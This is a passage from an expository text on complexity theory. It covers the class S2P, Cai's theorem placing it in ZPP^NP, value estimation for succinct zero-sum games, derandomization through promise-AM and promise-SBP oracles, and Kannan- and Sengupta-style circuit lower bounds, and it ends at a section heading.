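Cai's loop can itself find circuits for SAT. Let each row of a matrix be a pair (φ, a) of a formula and an assignment, and let each column be a search circuit. The entry is 1 if a satisfies φ and the circuit fails to find a satisfying assignment for φ, and 0 otherwise. If a correct search circuit of the chosen size exists, its column contains only zeros, so the loop can't accept. When the loop rejects, it has either a single correct circuit or a sample of circuits where, for every satisfiable formula, at least one circuit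 finds a satisfying assignment. Running the circuits and checking their outputs decides SAT.

This matrix comes from *On the Complexity of Succinct Zero-Sum Games* (Fortnow, Impagliazzo and colleagues, 2008), where it is the payoff table of a game.

### The verifier's matrix as a game

In a *zero-sum game*, one player's gain is the other's loss. An S2P matrix becomes such a game if the yes-prover chooses a row y, the no-prover chooses a column z, and the no-prover pays the yes-prover the entry in that row and column. A game is *succinct* if a small circuit computes any entry of its payoff matrix, as the verifier's circuit does here.

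A player may also choose a certificate at random, using a probability distribution called a *mixed strategy*. By John von Neumann's minmax theorem, every such game has a *value* v such that the yes-prover has a mixed strategy with an average payoff of at least v against every column, and the no-prover has one that limits the yes-prover's average payoff to at most v against every row.

The altered four-by-four matrix, in which neither side has an irrefutable certificate, has value 1/2. If the yes-prover picks row 01 or row 10 with equal probability, every column loses to at least one of them, so the yes-prover wins at least half the time. If the no-prover picks column 00 or column 01 with equal probability, no row beats both, so the yes-prover wins at most half the time.

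If x ∈ L, the yes-prover can always play an irrefutable row, so the value is 1. If x ∉ L, the no-prover can always play an irrefutable column, so the value is 0. Conversely, if the value is 1, some mixed strategy wins against every column with certainty, so every row it uses is irrefutable. The S2P promise is therefore equivalent to the value being 0 or 1, and an estimate within 1/4 of the value is enough to decide whether x ∈ L.

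Computing the exact value of a succinct game is complete for EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. Even estimating the value up to a constant factor is hard, because such an estimate would distinguish a value of zero from a tiny positive one. For example, if each row beats only the column with the same number, a game with 256-bit certificates has value 2^(−256). The value is positive exactly when every column loses to some row, which is a Π2 condition. Fortnow and colleagues conclude that if a Σ2 computation could find the value up to a constant factor, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. However, an estimate with a fixed *additive* error doesn't have to separate 2^(−256) from 0.

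### Reweighting instead of eliminating

To estimate the value, Fortnow and colleagues adapt the *multiplicative weights* algorithm of Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire. Every column starts with the same weight. Each round then has two steps:

1. Sample columns with probability proportional to their weights, and use the oracle to find a row y that beats nearly as much of the total weight as any row can.
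2. Multiply the weight of every column that y beats by a fixed number β below 1.

After T rounds, drawing one of the T rows found in step 1 with equal probability is a near-optimal strategy for the yes-prover. To see why, treat the weights in each round as a mixed strategy for the no-prover. The row found in that round is nearly the best reply, so it wins with probability at least v − σ, where σ is the allowed error in step 1. Freund and Schapire proved that the no-prover's average loss over all rounds exceeds that of the best single column by at most

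ε = 3√(ln N / T),

where N is the number of columns. Even the best column therefore loses to at least a fraction v − σ − ε of the listed rows, and every other column loses to at least as many. A similar argument shows that the average of the no-prover's T mixed strategies is near-optimal for that side.

With β = 0, a column would lose all its weight at its first defeat, and the columns with weight left would be exactly Cai's surviving set. This is safe under the S2P promise, because an irrefutable column never loses. In other games, an optimal strategy may have to use columns that sometimes lose, such as columns 00 and 01 in the altered matrix. The algorithm therefore uses a β close to 1, so that each defeat reduces a column's weight only slightly.

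A table of the weights would have N entries, but the algorithm doesn't need one because it can compute each weight from the rows found so far. A column that has lost to d of those rows has weight β^d. To sample columns in proportion to their weights, Fortnow and colleagues give each column a set of numbered tickets. With β = 1/2 and three rows on the list, a column that has never lost gets 8 tickets, and columns with one, two or three losses get 4, 2 and 1. A fast test can check whether a pair of a column and a ticket number is valid, so the exactly uniform sampler of Bellare and colleagues can draw a valid pair. The algorithm then keeps the column and discards the ticket.

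Step 1 also does more than Cai's search for y\*, which only checks whether some row beats every sampled column. The algorithm here draws enough columns that, with high probability, every row's success rate on the sample is within σ/2 of its success rate on the weighted set. It then uses binary search to find the largest w for which some row beats at least w of the sampled columns, and recovers a row that achieves it.

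An unlucky sample could spoil the result, so the algorithm checks its answer before giving one. It has an estimate u, the list of rows, and a list of columns drawn from the no-prover's average strategy. For a target error of δ, two tests with the NP oracle determine whether

- every column loses to at least a fraction u − δ/2 of the listed rows, and
- no row beats more than a fraction u + δ/2 of the listed columns.

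The first condition implies v ≥ u − δ/2, and the second implies v ≤ u + δ/2. If both hold, the estimate is correct regardless of the algorithm's random choices. Otherwise the algorithm reports failure, which happens with small probability. Applying the algorithm to an S2P matrix with δ = 1/4 proves Cai's theorem.

This proof needs far more rounds than Cai's. For 256-bit certificates and δ = 1/4, the constants in the paper lead to about 3.7 million rounds, and each defeat reduces a column's weight by about 1%. Cai's loop needs only 240 successful rounds. However, the game algorithm works for every game value between 0 and 1 and outputs near-optimal strategies for both sides. If x ∈ L, at least three quarters of the rows it lists beat any given column. For an S2P matrix, Chakaravarthy and Roy's construction achieves the same fraction with 3,598 rows, but it requires knowing in advance which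 side is right.

If a correct circuit exists, the matrix of formulas and search circuits has value 0. The algorithm then finds a list of circuits such that, for every satisfiable formula, at least three quarters of the circuits solve it.

### A complete problem for promise-S2P

*Promise-S2P* is the version of S2P for promise problems, so the correct side needs an irrefutable certificate only on inputs the promise covers. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and a fast algorithm can translate every other problem in the class into it.

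**Theorem (Fortnow, Impagliazzo, Kabanets and Umans).** The following problem is complete for promise-S2P: given a succinct game, a threshold u and a number k written in unary, decide whether the game's value is at least u + 1/k or at most u − 1/k.

Because k is written in unary, as a string of k ones, the running time may grow polynomially with k. One direction of the proof is immediate. An S2P matrix has value 1 or 0, so u = 1/2 and k = 3 are enough to tell the two cases apart.

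For the other direction, we need a game in which the side favored by the value has an irrefutable certificate, even if it has none in the original game. In the new game, each prover submits a *list* of certificates. The verifier plays every y on one list against every z on the other, and accepts if the yes-prover wins more than a fraction u of these matches.

Short lists suffice because a player can play near-optimally by choosing uniformly from a list whose length is logarithmic in the number of the opponent's options, as Lipton and Young (2002) show in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*. One can find such a list by drawing certificates from an optimal mixed strategy. By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, some list of length about ln N/(2ε²) performs within ε of the game's value against all N opposing certificates.

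If u = 1/2 and k = 10, for example, the value is either at least 0.6 or at most 0.4. With 256-bit certificates, lists of 35,490 entries are accurate to within 0.05. If the value is at least 0.6, the yes-prover has a list that wins at least 55% of its matches against any single z, and therefore against any list of z's. That list is an irrefutable certificate in the new game. The verifier has to check about 1.26 billion pairs, but the number of pairs grows only polynomially in n and k.

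The theorem shows that any game in which one side has a noticeable advantage can be converted into one where that side has an unbeatable submission, so requiring irrefutable certificates is less demanding than it seems. Judging a game whose value is known to be 0 or 1 is therefore as hard as judging one whose value is known only to be above 0.6 or below 0.4. Cai's proof also works for promise-S2P, so his loop can estimate the value of any succinct game if it runs on the game with lists.

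The problem is complete for promise-S2P, the promise version of the class. Games with values too close to u fall outside the promise, so the problem is not a language and is not in S2P itself. Fortnow and colleagues believed it was the first natural problem shown to be complete for promise-S2P.

It also gives a short proof that S2P contains MA. The yes-prover submits Merlin's certificate and a string of bits r, and the no-prover submits a string w of the same length. Arthur uses the bitwise XOR of r and w as his coin flips. Either prover can make these coins uniformly random by choosing its string uniformly at random, whatever the other submits. If Arthur errs with probability below 1/3, the value of the game is therefore above 2/3 when x ∈ L and below 1/3 otherwise.

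A second complete problem is to distinguish matrices in which k of the yes-prover's rows together beat every column from those in which any set of rows that does so has at least k · n/log n rows, where n is the number of bits in a column's label. For n = 256, the gap is a factor of 32. S2P matrices are the extreme case, because one row is enough if x ∈ L and no set of rows is enough if x ∉ L.

In the comparison below, N is the number of candidates at the start, and the entry for the number of rounds assumes that the samples are good:

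| | Bshouty and colleagues | Cai | Fortnow and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What is sampled** | circuits that fit all counterexamples so far | no-prover certificates that beat every listed y | no-prover certificates, in proportion to their weights |
| **What each round finds** | an input on which the sampled majority is wrong | a y that beats the whole sample | a y that beats nearly as much of the sample as possible |
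| **What changes** | at least a quarter of the circuits drop out | at least half of the survivors drop out | every z that loses to y keeps a fraction β of its weight |
| **Number of rounds** | at most about 2.4 log N | at most log N | about 9 ln N/σ², with σ = δ/12 |
| **Output** | a circuit for f | which prover is right | the value to within δ, and a near-optimal list for each side |

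## Replacing random samples with approximate counting

In each round, Cai's loop, the circuit learner and the game algorithm use randomness only to draw a sample. Theorists have removed the randomness from Cai's algorithm in two ways. One replaces the random sample with a list that only looks random, which works if an unproved assumption about circuits is true. The other needs no such assumption, but it replaces the NP oracle with one that can also estimate the sizes of very large sets.

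### Samples that only look random

Shaltiel and Umans (2006), in *Pseudorandomness for Approximate Counting and Sampling*, observed that Cai's algorithm is a reduction to sampling, and that the reduction itself uses no randomness. They replace the sample with a *conditional discrepancy set*, a short list that small circuits can't tell apart from the set it stands for. A list T does this for the surviving set Z(Y), with error δ, if every circuit D up to some polynomial size satisfies

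|Pr[D(z) = 1 for random z in Z(Y)] − Pr[D(t) = 1 for random t in T]| ≤ δ.

For any y, a small circuit with x and y built in can test whether y beats z. If y\* beats everything in T, its circuit accepts all of T, so it must accept at least a fraction 1 − δ of the survivors. With δ = 1/4, y\* therefore beats at least three quarters of them. The definition covers every small circuit, so one list works for all 2^n certificates. The proof therefore needs no union bound, and no round can fail because of a bad sample.

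The assumption is that E^NP contains a language that *single-valued nondeterministic circuits* of size 2^(εn) cannot decide, for some constant ε > 0 and all large enough n. E^NP is the class of languages that an algorithm with an NP oracle can decide in time 2^(O(n)). A single-valued nondeterministic circuit receives a guess along with its input, and outputs a value and a flag. For every input, some guess must set the flag to 1, and whenever the flag is 1, the value must be correct.

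The hard language can replace random coins. There are only n^c inputs of c log n bits, for a constant c, so an algorithm with an NP oracle can write out a table of the language's answers on all of them in polynomial time. Yet no circuit of size n^(εc) computes this table. A *pseudorandom generator* turns the table into a polynomial-length list of strings that small circuits can't distinguish from random ones, because a small circuit that told them apart could be used to build a small circuit for the hard language.

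Shaltiel and Umans use these strings in place of the random bits in the hashing procedures for counting and sampling. Under the assumption, this makes Cai's algorithm deterministic, so S2P ⊆ P^NP. S2P contains P^NP unconditionally, so the assumption implies that the two classes are equal.

A more direct approach is to derandomize Cai's algorithm without looking at how it uses its random bits. Klivans and van Melkebeek had shown how to do this for every algorithm in BPP^NP, but they had to assume hardness even for circuits that can query SAT. That assumption also implies that ZPP^NP equals P^NP. For S2P alone, the weaker assumption that theorists use to derandomize AM, a class of interactive proofs, is enough.

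### A deterministic algorithm with a promise-AM oracle

In MA, Merlin sends a certificate before Arthur flips coins. AM reverses the order: Arthur sends a random string r, and Merlin replies with a string w that may depend on r. A promise problem is in *promise-AM* if there is a fast test A such that

- if x is a "yes" instance, then for every r there is a w with A(x, r, w) = 1;
- if x is a "no" instance, then such a w exists for at most half of the strings r.

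P^prAM is the class of languages that a deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can decide with an oracle for such a problem. As before, the algorithm must be correct no matter how the oracle answers queries outside the promise.

Chakaravarthy and Roy proved in 2008 that S2P ⊆ P^prAM. Their algorithm repeatedly looks for a row that beats at least half of the surviving columns, building the row one bit at a time. It rates each prefix by the largest fraction of surviving columns that any row starting with it beats. If the matrix has an irrefutable row, the empty prefix has rating 1. At each bit, the algorithm asks the oracle about both extensions and keeps one whose rating is at most 1/n² below the lower bound guaranteed for the current prefix. After n bits, it has a complete row that beats at least a fraction 1 − 1/n of the surviving columns.

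That is much more than the required half. For 256-bit certificates, each row leaves at most 1/256 of the remaining columns, so 33 rows are enough to eliminate all of them.

A promise-AM oracle can rate a prefix because Merlin can name the best row, and Arthur can use hashing to check that this row beats many survivors. Under suitable random hash functions, Merlin can always point out collisions in a large set, but usually not in a small one. This test can only separate sizes that differ by a large factor, while the two ratings differ by as little as 1/n². Chakaravarthy and Roy therefore replace single columns with sequences of columns, and count a sequence as a win if the row beats a large enough share of its members. A row with the higher rating wins at least half of the sequences, and a row with the lower rating wins almost none. Each sequence has 16n⁵ columns, which is polynomial but impractical,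 since it is about 18 trillion for n = 256.

The algorithm is deterministic, but the definition of promise-AM involves randomness. A randomized algorithm with an NP oracle can simulate the promise-AM oracle with a small chance of error, so P^prAM ⊆ BPP^NP. For S2P, the randomized algorithm can avoid errors by checking the final list with an NP query and answering "don't know" if the list is faulty, which gives another proof of Cai's theorem.

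Randomness is also easier to remove once it is in the oracle. Under the same assumption about E^NP as above, a construction by Miltersen and Vinodchandran replaces a promise-AM oracle with an NP oracle, which gives a second proof that S2P = P^NP. Chakaravarthy and Roy also extend their algorithm to find near-optimal strategies in succinct zero-sum games. Under the same assumption, the construction lets this extended algorithm run in deterministic polynomial time with an NP oracle.

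### Promise-SBP and approximate counting

Here the promise-AM oracle both guesses a row and estimates how many columns that row beats. In November 2026, Hirsch and Volkovich showed that the oracle only needs to do the estimation.

Their oracle solves the approximate counting problem from the first section, which is to decide, given a circuit and a number m, whether at least m inputs or at most m/2 inputs make the circuit output 1. *Promise-SBP* is the class of promise problems that a fast algorithm can translate into this one. Böhler, Glaßer and Meister originally defined SBP ("small bounded-error polynomial time") using randomized algorithms. An SBP algorithm accepts "yes" instances with probability at least (1 + ε) · 2^(−p) and "no" instances with probability at most (1 − ε) · 2^(−p), where p is a polynomial in the input length and ε is a positive constant. BPP requires a gap between constants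 such as 1/3 and 2/3, but in SBP both probabilities can be exponentially small, as long as their ratio is bounded away from 1.

SBP lies between MA and AM. The corresponding complete problem for promise-AM is to estimate the size of a set whose members have short certificates but may have no fast membership test. This problem seems harder, and there is an oracle relative to which SBP and AM differ.

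An oracle that only distinguishes a count of m from a count of m/2 can give precise estimates. Hirsch and Volkovich (2026), in *Upper and Lower Bounds for the Linear Ordering Principle*, combine k copies of a circuit into one that accepts a sequence of k inputs exactly when the original accepts all of them. If the original accepts N inputs, the new circuit accepts N^k sequences. The oracle estimates N^k to within a factor of 4, and taking the kth root gives N to within a factor of 4^(1/k). With 30 copies, this factor is about 1.047.

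The oracle also detects empty sets without error. When m = 1, it distinguishes circuits that accept at least one input from those that accept at most 1/2, which means none. Every circuit satisfies this promise, so the oracle can solve SAT.

### The counting procedure

Let the yes-prover's certificates have length a and the no-prover's have length b. The procedure keeps a list R of rows and a list T of columns, both empty at first. Y is the set of rows that beat every column in T, and Z is the set of columns that beat every row in R.

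1. If Z is empty, output R. If Y is empty, output T.
2. Look at the submatrix where the rows in Y meet the columns in Z. Estimate its number of ones and its number of zeros, each to within a factor of 2.
3. If the estimate for ones is at least as large, find a row in Y that beats more than a quarter of Z, and append it to R. Otherwise find a column in Z that beats more than a quarter of Y, and append it to T.
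4. Return to step 1.

Each estimate in step 2 is at least the true count and at most twice the true count. If the ones get the larger estimate, the submatrix has at most twice as many zeros as ones, so at least a third of its entries are ones. A row in Y therefore beats, on average, at least a third of Z.

To find a good row, the algorithm splits Y into the rows that start with 0 and the rows that start with 1. The average for Y is a weighted mean of the averages for the two parts, so at least one part has an average at least as high as Y's. For each part, the algorithm divides the estimated number of ones by the estimated number of rows, and it keeps the part with the higher ratio. If one part is empty, it keeps the other. It then splits the remaining rows on the second bit, and continues bit by bit until one row remains.

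Approximate counting is enough because both numbers in this division are sizes of sets with fast membership tests. Rating a prefix by its best row instead would require a guess.

The estimates could favor the wrong half when the two averages are close. To limit the damage, the algorithm estimates each count to within a factor of 1 + ε, where ε = 1/(8d) and d is the larger of a and b. A wrong choice then lowers the average by a factor of at most (1 + ε)². Over all a bits, the loss is at most

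(1 + ε)^(2a) ≤ e^(1/4) ≈ 1.284 < 4/3.

The search starts with an average of at least |Z|/3, so the final row beats more than (3/4) · |Z|/3 = |Z|/4 columns. The search for a column works the same way with zeros in place of ones.

Each round therefore removes more than a quarter of either Y or Z, so the product |Y| · |Z|, which starts at 2^(a+b), falls below 3/4 of its previous value. Since (3/4)³ = 27/64, three rounds reduce the product by more than half, which gives the bound of 3(a + b) + 1 entries. For a = b = 100, the bound is 601, although calculating directly with the factor 3/4 gives at most 482 rounds. If binary search finds each estimate to the accuracy above, a round takes fewer than 8,000 oracle queries.

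### The procedure on a small matrix

The 16-by-16 matrix from the section on finding a good certificate has 84 ones and 172 zeros. Even with a factor-of-2 error, the zeros get the larger estimate, so the procedure begins with a column. Suppose it lists column 3. Only rows 0, 2, 3, 7 and 11 beat that column, so Y consists of these five rows, while Z still contains all sixteen columns.

The submatrix now has 40 ones and 40 zeros, so either estimate may be larger. If it is the one for ones, the algorithm looks for a row:

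| Bit | Rows with 0 here | Average number of columns beaten | Rows with 1 here | Average number of columns beaten | Bit chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0, 2, 3, 7 | 9 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Second | 0, 2, 3 | 10.7 | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 12 | 2, 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0 | 12 | none | – | 0 |

The table shows exact averages, but the differences are large enough that estimates with ε = 1/32 would lead to the same choices. The search returns row 0. At the third bit it discards row 2, the only irrefutable row, because row 3 lowers the average. Chakaravarthy and Roy's search would have kept row 2, since it compares the best row on each side, and 16 is more than 12.

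Row 0 eliminates columns 0 to 11. Row 2 is still in Y, because the search only looks for a row to append and doesn't remove the others. In the remaining rounds, the procedure either finds row 2 at once or first lists another column that leaves row 2 as the only row in Y. Either way, it outputs rows 0 and 2.

The comparison in step 2 is essential when ones are rare. In the diagonal matrix, where each row except the last has a single 1, the average row beats fewer than two columns, so an above-average row could be almost useless. Because most entries are zeros, the procedure lists a column instead. Any column in this matrix beats all but one or two rows, and the all-ones row is always among those left. The procedure finds the all-ones row once columns have beaten the other rows or it outweighs them in the average. Cai's loop needs a random sample with two different columns to find this row.

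### Why it never gives the wrong side

If the matrix has an irrefutable row, that row beats every column the procedure could list. It therefore stays in Y in every round, so Y is never empty and the procedure can't output T. The number of rounds is bounded, so the procedure must output R. By the same argument, an irrefutable column guarantees that the output is T.

The proof doesn't depend on whether the procedure compared the ones and zeros correctly, or on how the oracle answered queries outside its promise. Those answers can change which certificates appear on the lists, but when one side has an irrefutable certificate, they can't change whether the procedure outputs a list of rows or a list of columns. The algorithm accepts if the output is a list of rows and rejects if it is a list of columns. This proves S2P ⊆ P^prSBP with a deterministic algorithm that doesn't need a final check of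 the list.

The procedure also stops on matrices where neither side has an irrefutable certificate. Hirsch and Volkovich use this to prove a stronger theorem:

**Theorem.** P^prS2P ⊆ P^prSBP.

P^prS2P is defined like P^prAM, but with a promise-S2P problem as the oracle. The proof replaces each oracle query with a run of the counting procedure. If the query satisfies the promise, the run gives the correct answer. Otherwise it still gives some answer in polynomial time, which is enough because the algorithm that made the query must work whatever the answer is. Since estimating the value of a succinct game is complete for promise-S2P, a binary search with this method also finds the value to within any fixed additive error.

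The procedure does find the irrefutable certificate for one kind of matrix. Suppose a fast test defines a linear order on the n-bit strings, and let row u beat column w if u = w or u comes before w. The first string in the order is then an irrefutable row, and it is the only row that beats the column with the same label. Any list of rows that together beat every column must contain it, so the answer is the earliest string on the list. Hirsch and Volkovich had developed the search by averages for this problem, with a procedure that moves from any string to one much closer to the start of the order.

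Approximate counting is now the only step in simulating S2P that seems to need randomness. If a deterministic algorithm with an NP oracle could count approximately, then P^prS2P, and therefore S2P, would equal P^NP. Aydinlioğlu, Gutfreund and colleagues (2011) showed in *Derandomizing Arthur-Merlin Games and Approximate Counting Implies Exponential-Size Lower Bounds* that such an algorithm would also imply a strong circuit lower bound, namely that E^NP contains a language requiring circuits of exponential size. This bound is for ordinary circuits, whereas Shaltiel and Umans's assumption is about nondeterministic ones.

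### How tight the bounds are

No one knows whether the converse of Cai's theorem, ZPP^NP ⊆ S2P, holds. The proof that S2P contains P^NP doesn't extend to randomized algorithms. In that proof, both provers submit transcripts of the same run, so a true transcript contains the certificate that exposes the first false "no" in the other. With a ZPP^NP algorithm, the provers could choose different coin flips, and their runs might share no queries. The prover who is wrong must still include a false "no", but the opponent doesn't know in advance which formula it will be about. The verifier could combine random strings from both provers, as in the proof that S2P contains MA, but then neither prover could write out the run beforehand.

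Cai and Chakaravarthy (2006), in *On zero error algorithms having oracle access to one query*, proved the converse, ZPP^(NP[1]) ⊆ S2P, for algorithms that make at most one NP query on each run. They also explained why replacing S2P with P^NP would be hard. A zero-error algorithm can decide any language in BPP with one query, so this would prove that BPP ⊆ P^NP, a long-standing open problem.

It is also unknown how ZPP^NP compares with P^prSBP. Both contain S2P and lie in BPP^NP. A randomized algorithm with an NP oracle can estimate any count that a P^prSBP algorithm uses, but a bad estimate could lead to a wrong answer, and in general there is no list to check at the end. In the other direction, the approximate counting oracle can't directly count the coin sequences on which a ZPP^NP algorithm accepts, because it only counts sets that an ordinary circuit can recognise, and recognising these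 sequences takes NP queries. Hirsch and Volkovich ask whether ZPP^NP ⊆ P^prSBP. If so, their bound on S2P would follow from Cai's theorem.

A related question is whether P^prS2P is larger than S2P. An ordinary S2P oracle adds no power, since P^S2P = S2P. Hirsch and Volkovich can prove the same for a promise-problem oracle only if the algorithm makes all its queries at once, so that each prover can submit certificates for the whole list. If later queries depend on earlier answers, the answer to a single query outside the promise can change all the queries after it, and the provers can't predict which queries will need certificates.

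The counting procedure is sequential too, since each bit of a row depends on the previous bits and each round depends on the lists built so far. If one could ask all its queries at once, S2P would lie in BPP_path, a version of BPP that measures the error only among the runs that pass an extra test, even if such runs are extremely rare. BPP_path lies in PP, so this would imply P^NP ⊆ PP. Richard Beigel constructed an oracle relative to which that inclusion fails, so a parallel version would require a non-relativizing technique.

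There is also reason to doubt that a parallel version exists. Shaltiel and Umans proved that, under the assumption theorists use to derandomize AM, BPP_path equals the class of languages decidable with NP queries asked all at once. If S2P were in BPP_path, that class would contain P^NP, so adapting NP queries to earlier answers would not let polynomial-time algorithms decide any more languages.

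## Why S2P has no circuits of any fixed polynomial size

Cai's theorem and its variants limit how powerful S2P can be. In the other direction, S2P provably contains languages that small circuits cannot decide:

**Theorem.** For every k, there is a language in S2P that is not in SIZE(n^k).

With k = 10, some language in S2P needs more than n^10 gates at infinitely many input lengths n, and even more than 1,000 · n^10. The hard language may depend on k, since a language that needs more than n^10 gates could still have circuits with n^12 gates. The theorem therefore doesn't show that S2P lies outside P/poly. Showing that would require a single S2P language outside SIZE(n^k) for every k. *Circuit Size versus Uniform Complexity* (Beame, 2008) shows that circuits with three times as many gates can compute new functions until the size approaches 2^n/n, so P/poly itself contains a different hard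 language for each k.

Even these limited bounds are hard to prove. Algorithms with more time can solve more problems, but the classical proof of this does not carry over to circuits, because a circuit family can use a new design for every input length. The best known lower bound for a function in P is about 3.5n gates, according to *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (Chukhin, Gajulapalli and colleagues, 2026). Nobody has proved an n^k bound for NP.

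For any fixed k, the proof for S2P starts with a language higher up in the polynomial hierarchy that has no circuits of size n^k. If SAT has polynomial-size circuits, the whole hierarchy collapses to S2P, so S2P contains this language. If SAT has no polynomial-size circuits, then SAT itself is a language in S2P with no circuits of size n^k.

### A hard language in the polynomial hierarchy

In *Circuit-size Lower Bounds and Non-reducibility to Sparse Sets*, Kannan (1981) found the first hard languages of this kind. The construction relies on Claude Shannon's argument that there are more Boolean functions than small circuits.

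Suppose k = 1 and inputs have n = 100 bits. To rule out all circuits with O(n) gates, we look for a function that needs more than n² = 10,000 gates. The encoding from the circuit-learning example uses at most 30 bits per gate for circuits with up to 10,000 gates, so there are at most 2^300,000 such circuits.

The *truth table* of a function lists its outputs on all possible inputs. A function of 19 bits has a table with 2^19 = 524,288 entries, so there are 2^524,288 such functions. Fewer than one in 2^224,000 of them has a circuit with at most 10,000 gates.

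Let ℓ be the smallest integer for which 2^ℓ exceeds the number of bits needed to describe a circuit with n^(k+1) gates. We call the truth table of an ℓ-bit function *hard* if no circuit with at most n^(k+1) gates computes it. Nearly all tables are hard, and their length is on the order of n^(k+1) log n, which is polynomial in n for any fixed k.

A random table is almost certainly hard, but a language needs one fixed answer for every input, so we sort the tables as binary numbers and take the first hard one. If we accepted an input whenever *some* hard table had a 1 in the corresponding position, we would accept every input, because nearly half of all tables are hard and have a 1 there.

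In a small example with functions of two bits and circuits of at most one gate, each table lists the outputs on 00, 01, 10 and 11. The first table, 0000, is constant and needs no gate. The second, 0001, needs one AND gate. The third, 0010, is the first hard table, because it is true only if the first bit is 1 and the second is 0, which takes a NOT gate and an AND gate.

Let f_n be the first hard table for inputs of length n. The language H_k contains an n-bit string x if all bits of x after the first ℓ are 0 and f_n has a 1 in the position given by the first ℓ bits. (For the few small n where ℓ is larger than n, H_k contains no strings of length n.) Fixing the last n − ℓ inputs of a circuit for H_k at 0 gives a circuit for f_n with no more gates. H_k therefore needs more than n^(k+1) gates at every large enough length, so it is outside SIZE(n^k).

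H_k is only slightly harder than this. A circuit with the table f_n built in decides H_k using on the order of n^(k+1) log n gates, so H_k is in SIZE(n^(k+2)) and therefore in P/poly.

### The quantifiers it takes to define H_k

To place H_k in the polynomial hierarchy, we have to write its definition with a fixed number of alternating quantifiers. Tell (2025), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Lower Bounds*, does this with three. If the last n − ℓ bits of x are 0, then x ∈ H_k exactly when

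- there exists a table f such that
- for every circuit C with at most n^(k+1) gates and every table g that comes before f,
- there exists a circuit C′ with at most n^(k+1) gates such that
- C does not compute f, C′ does compute g, and f has a 1 in the position given by x.

The condition on C makes f hard, and the condition on C′ makes every earlier table easy, so only f_n satisfies both. The final line can be checked in polynomial time by running both circuits on all 2^ℓ inputs. In the example with n = 100, this takes about ten billion gate evaluations.

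H_k is therefore in Σ3, the class of languages of the form "there exists u such that for all v there exists w". If we replace the last condition with "f has a 0 in that position", we get a description of the other strings that end in n − ℓ zeros, so H_k is also in Π3, the class of complements of Σ3 languages.

Kannan's original construction needed four quantifiers. It used functions of all n input bits, and no known polynomial-time algorithm can check whether two circuits agree on all 2^n inputs, so each comparison required a quantifier. If the circuits use only about k log n of their inputs, up to a constant factor, their truth tables are short enough to compare quickly. Richard Lipton describes these shorter tables as a padding trick in a blog post, *A Problem With Proving Problems Are Hard* (Lipton, 2010).

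### Sengupta's game

Lipton and Richard Karp proved in 1980 that the polynomial hierarchy collapses if SAT has polynomial-size circuits. Hirsch and Volkovich note that Karp and Lipton credited the collapse to the second level to Sipser. Sengupta later noticed that a well-known short proof of the theorem gives more:

**Theorem (Sengupta).** If SAT has polynomial-size circuits, then the polynomial hierarchy equals S2P.

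The main step is to show that S2P contains Π2. By Cook's theorem, we can write any language L in Π2 in terms of Boolean formulas: x ∈ L exactly when, for every string s, a certain formula φ(x, s) is satisfiable. A polynomial-time algorithm constructs the formula from x and s. Cai presents the proof as a game:

1. The yes-prover submits a circuit y that is supposed to solve SAT for formulas up to the size of φ(x, s).
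2. The no-prover submits a challenge string z.
3. The verifier constructs φ(x, z) and uses y to look for a satisfying assignment, one variable at a time. It accepts if the assignment it ends up with satisfies the formula, and rejects otherwise.

If x ∈ L, every formula φ(x, z) is satisfiable. By assumption, some polynomial-size circuit solves SAT, and the yes-prover submits it. The verifier then finds a satisfying assignment for every challenge, so this circuit is an irrefutable certificate.

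If x ∉ L, some string s makes φ(x, s) unsatisfiable, and the no-prover submits s. No circuit can lead the verifier to a satisfying assignment, because none exists, so s is irrefutable whether or not SAT has small circuits.

The yes-prover doesn't see the challenge, so it has to prepare for every possible one. A list with one assignment per challenge would be exponentially long, but the circuit can compute the assignment for any given challenge. The verifier must check this assignment, because otherwise the yes-prover could always win with a circuit that answers "satisfiable" to everything. The verifier also needs a polynomial bound on the size of y, but nobody has to know how to find the circuit.

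For example, let L be the language of *minimal* circuits. A circuit A is minimal if, for every smaller circuit B, there is an input on which A and B differ. This is a Π2 condition. In the game, the no-prover submits a smaller circuit B that it claims is equivalent to A, and the verifier uses the yes-prover's SAT circuit to search for an input on which they differ. If A is minimal, such an input exists, and a correct SAT circuit finds it. If A is not minimal, the no-prover submits a smaller circuit that is equivalent to A, so no search can succeed.

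The standard proof places L in Σ2 by rewriting the condition for x ∈ L as "there exists a circuit y such that for every challenge z, the verifier accepts". Sengupta added the observation that when x ∉ L, a single challenge makes the verifier reject every circuit, as S2P requires. Cai calls this the "book" proof, after Paul Erdős's imagined book containing the most elegant proof of every theorem, and traces it to a 1981 survey by John Hopcroft.

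Swapping the provers shows that S2P also contains Σ2. Since S2P lies inside both Σ2 and Π2 by the crossing argument, all three classes are equal. Now take a Σ3 condition, "there exists u such that for all v there exists w". The part after u is a Π2 condition, so we can rewrite it as a Σ2 condition. Its leading "there exists" merges with the quantifier over u, leaving only two alternating quantifiers. Every Σ3 language is therefore in Σ2, and repeating the argument puts every higher level in Σ2 as well. In particular, if SAT has polynomial-size circuits, then H_k is in S2P.

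### A direct game for H_k

The general collapse hides what the provers would submit for H_k itself, but under the same assumption we can write down a game for this language. Each prover submits a truth table together with a search circuit for SAT. The verifier rejects x at once if any of its last n − ℓ bits is 1. Otherwise it compares the tables:

- If the two tables are the same, the verifier outputs the entry in the position given by x.
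- If they differ, let g be the table that comes first in the order and h the other one. The prover who submitted h is claiming that every earlier table is easy, including g. The verifier uses that prover's search circuit to look for a circuit with at most n^(k+1) gates that computes g. If it finds one, it outputs the entry from h, and if not, the entry from g.

Suppose one prover submits the true table f_n and a correct search circuit. If the opponent's table comes before f_n, it has a small circuit, which the first prover's search circuit finds, so f_n decides the answer. If the opponent's table comes after f_n, the opponent's search circuit would have to produce a small circuit for f_n, but none exists, so f_n again decides the answer. The prover who is right about x can therefore guarantee the correct output.

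In the tiny example, the honest prover submits 0010. If an opponent submits 0001, the honest prover's search circuit finds the AND gate. An opponent who submits 0100 would need a one-gate circuit for 0010, which doesn't exist.

The certificates have polynomial length for each fixed k, but they are very long. With k = 1 and n = 100, each table has 524,288 entries, and the formula for the search has to describe a circuit of 10,000 gates running on all 524,288 inputs. The exponents also grow with k, so a single polynomial-time verifier can't handle all the languages H_k.

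### Combining the two cases

The theorem now follows from a case split.

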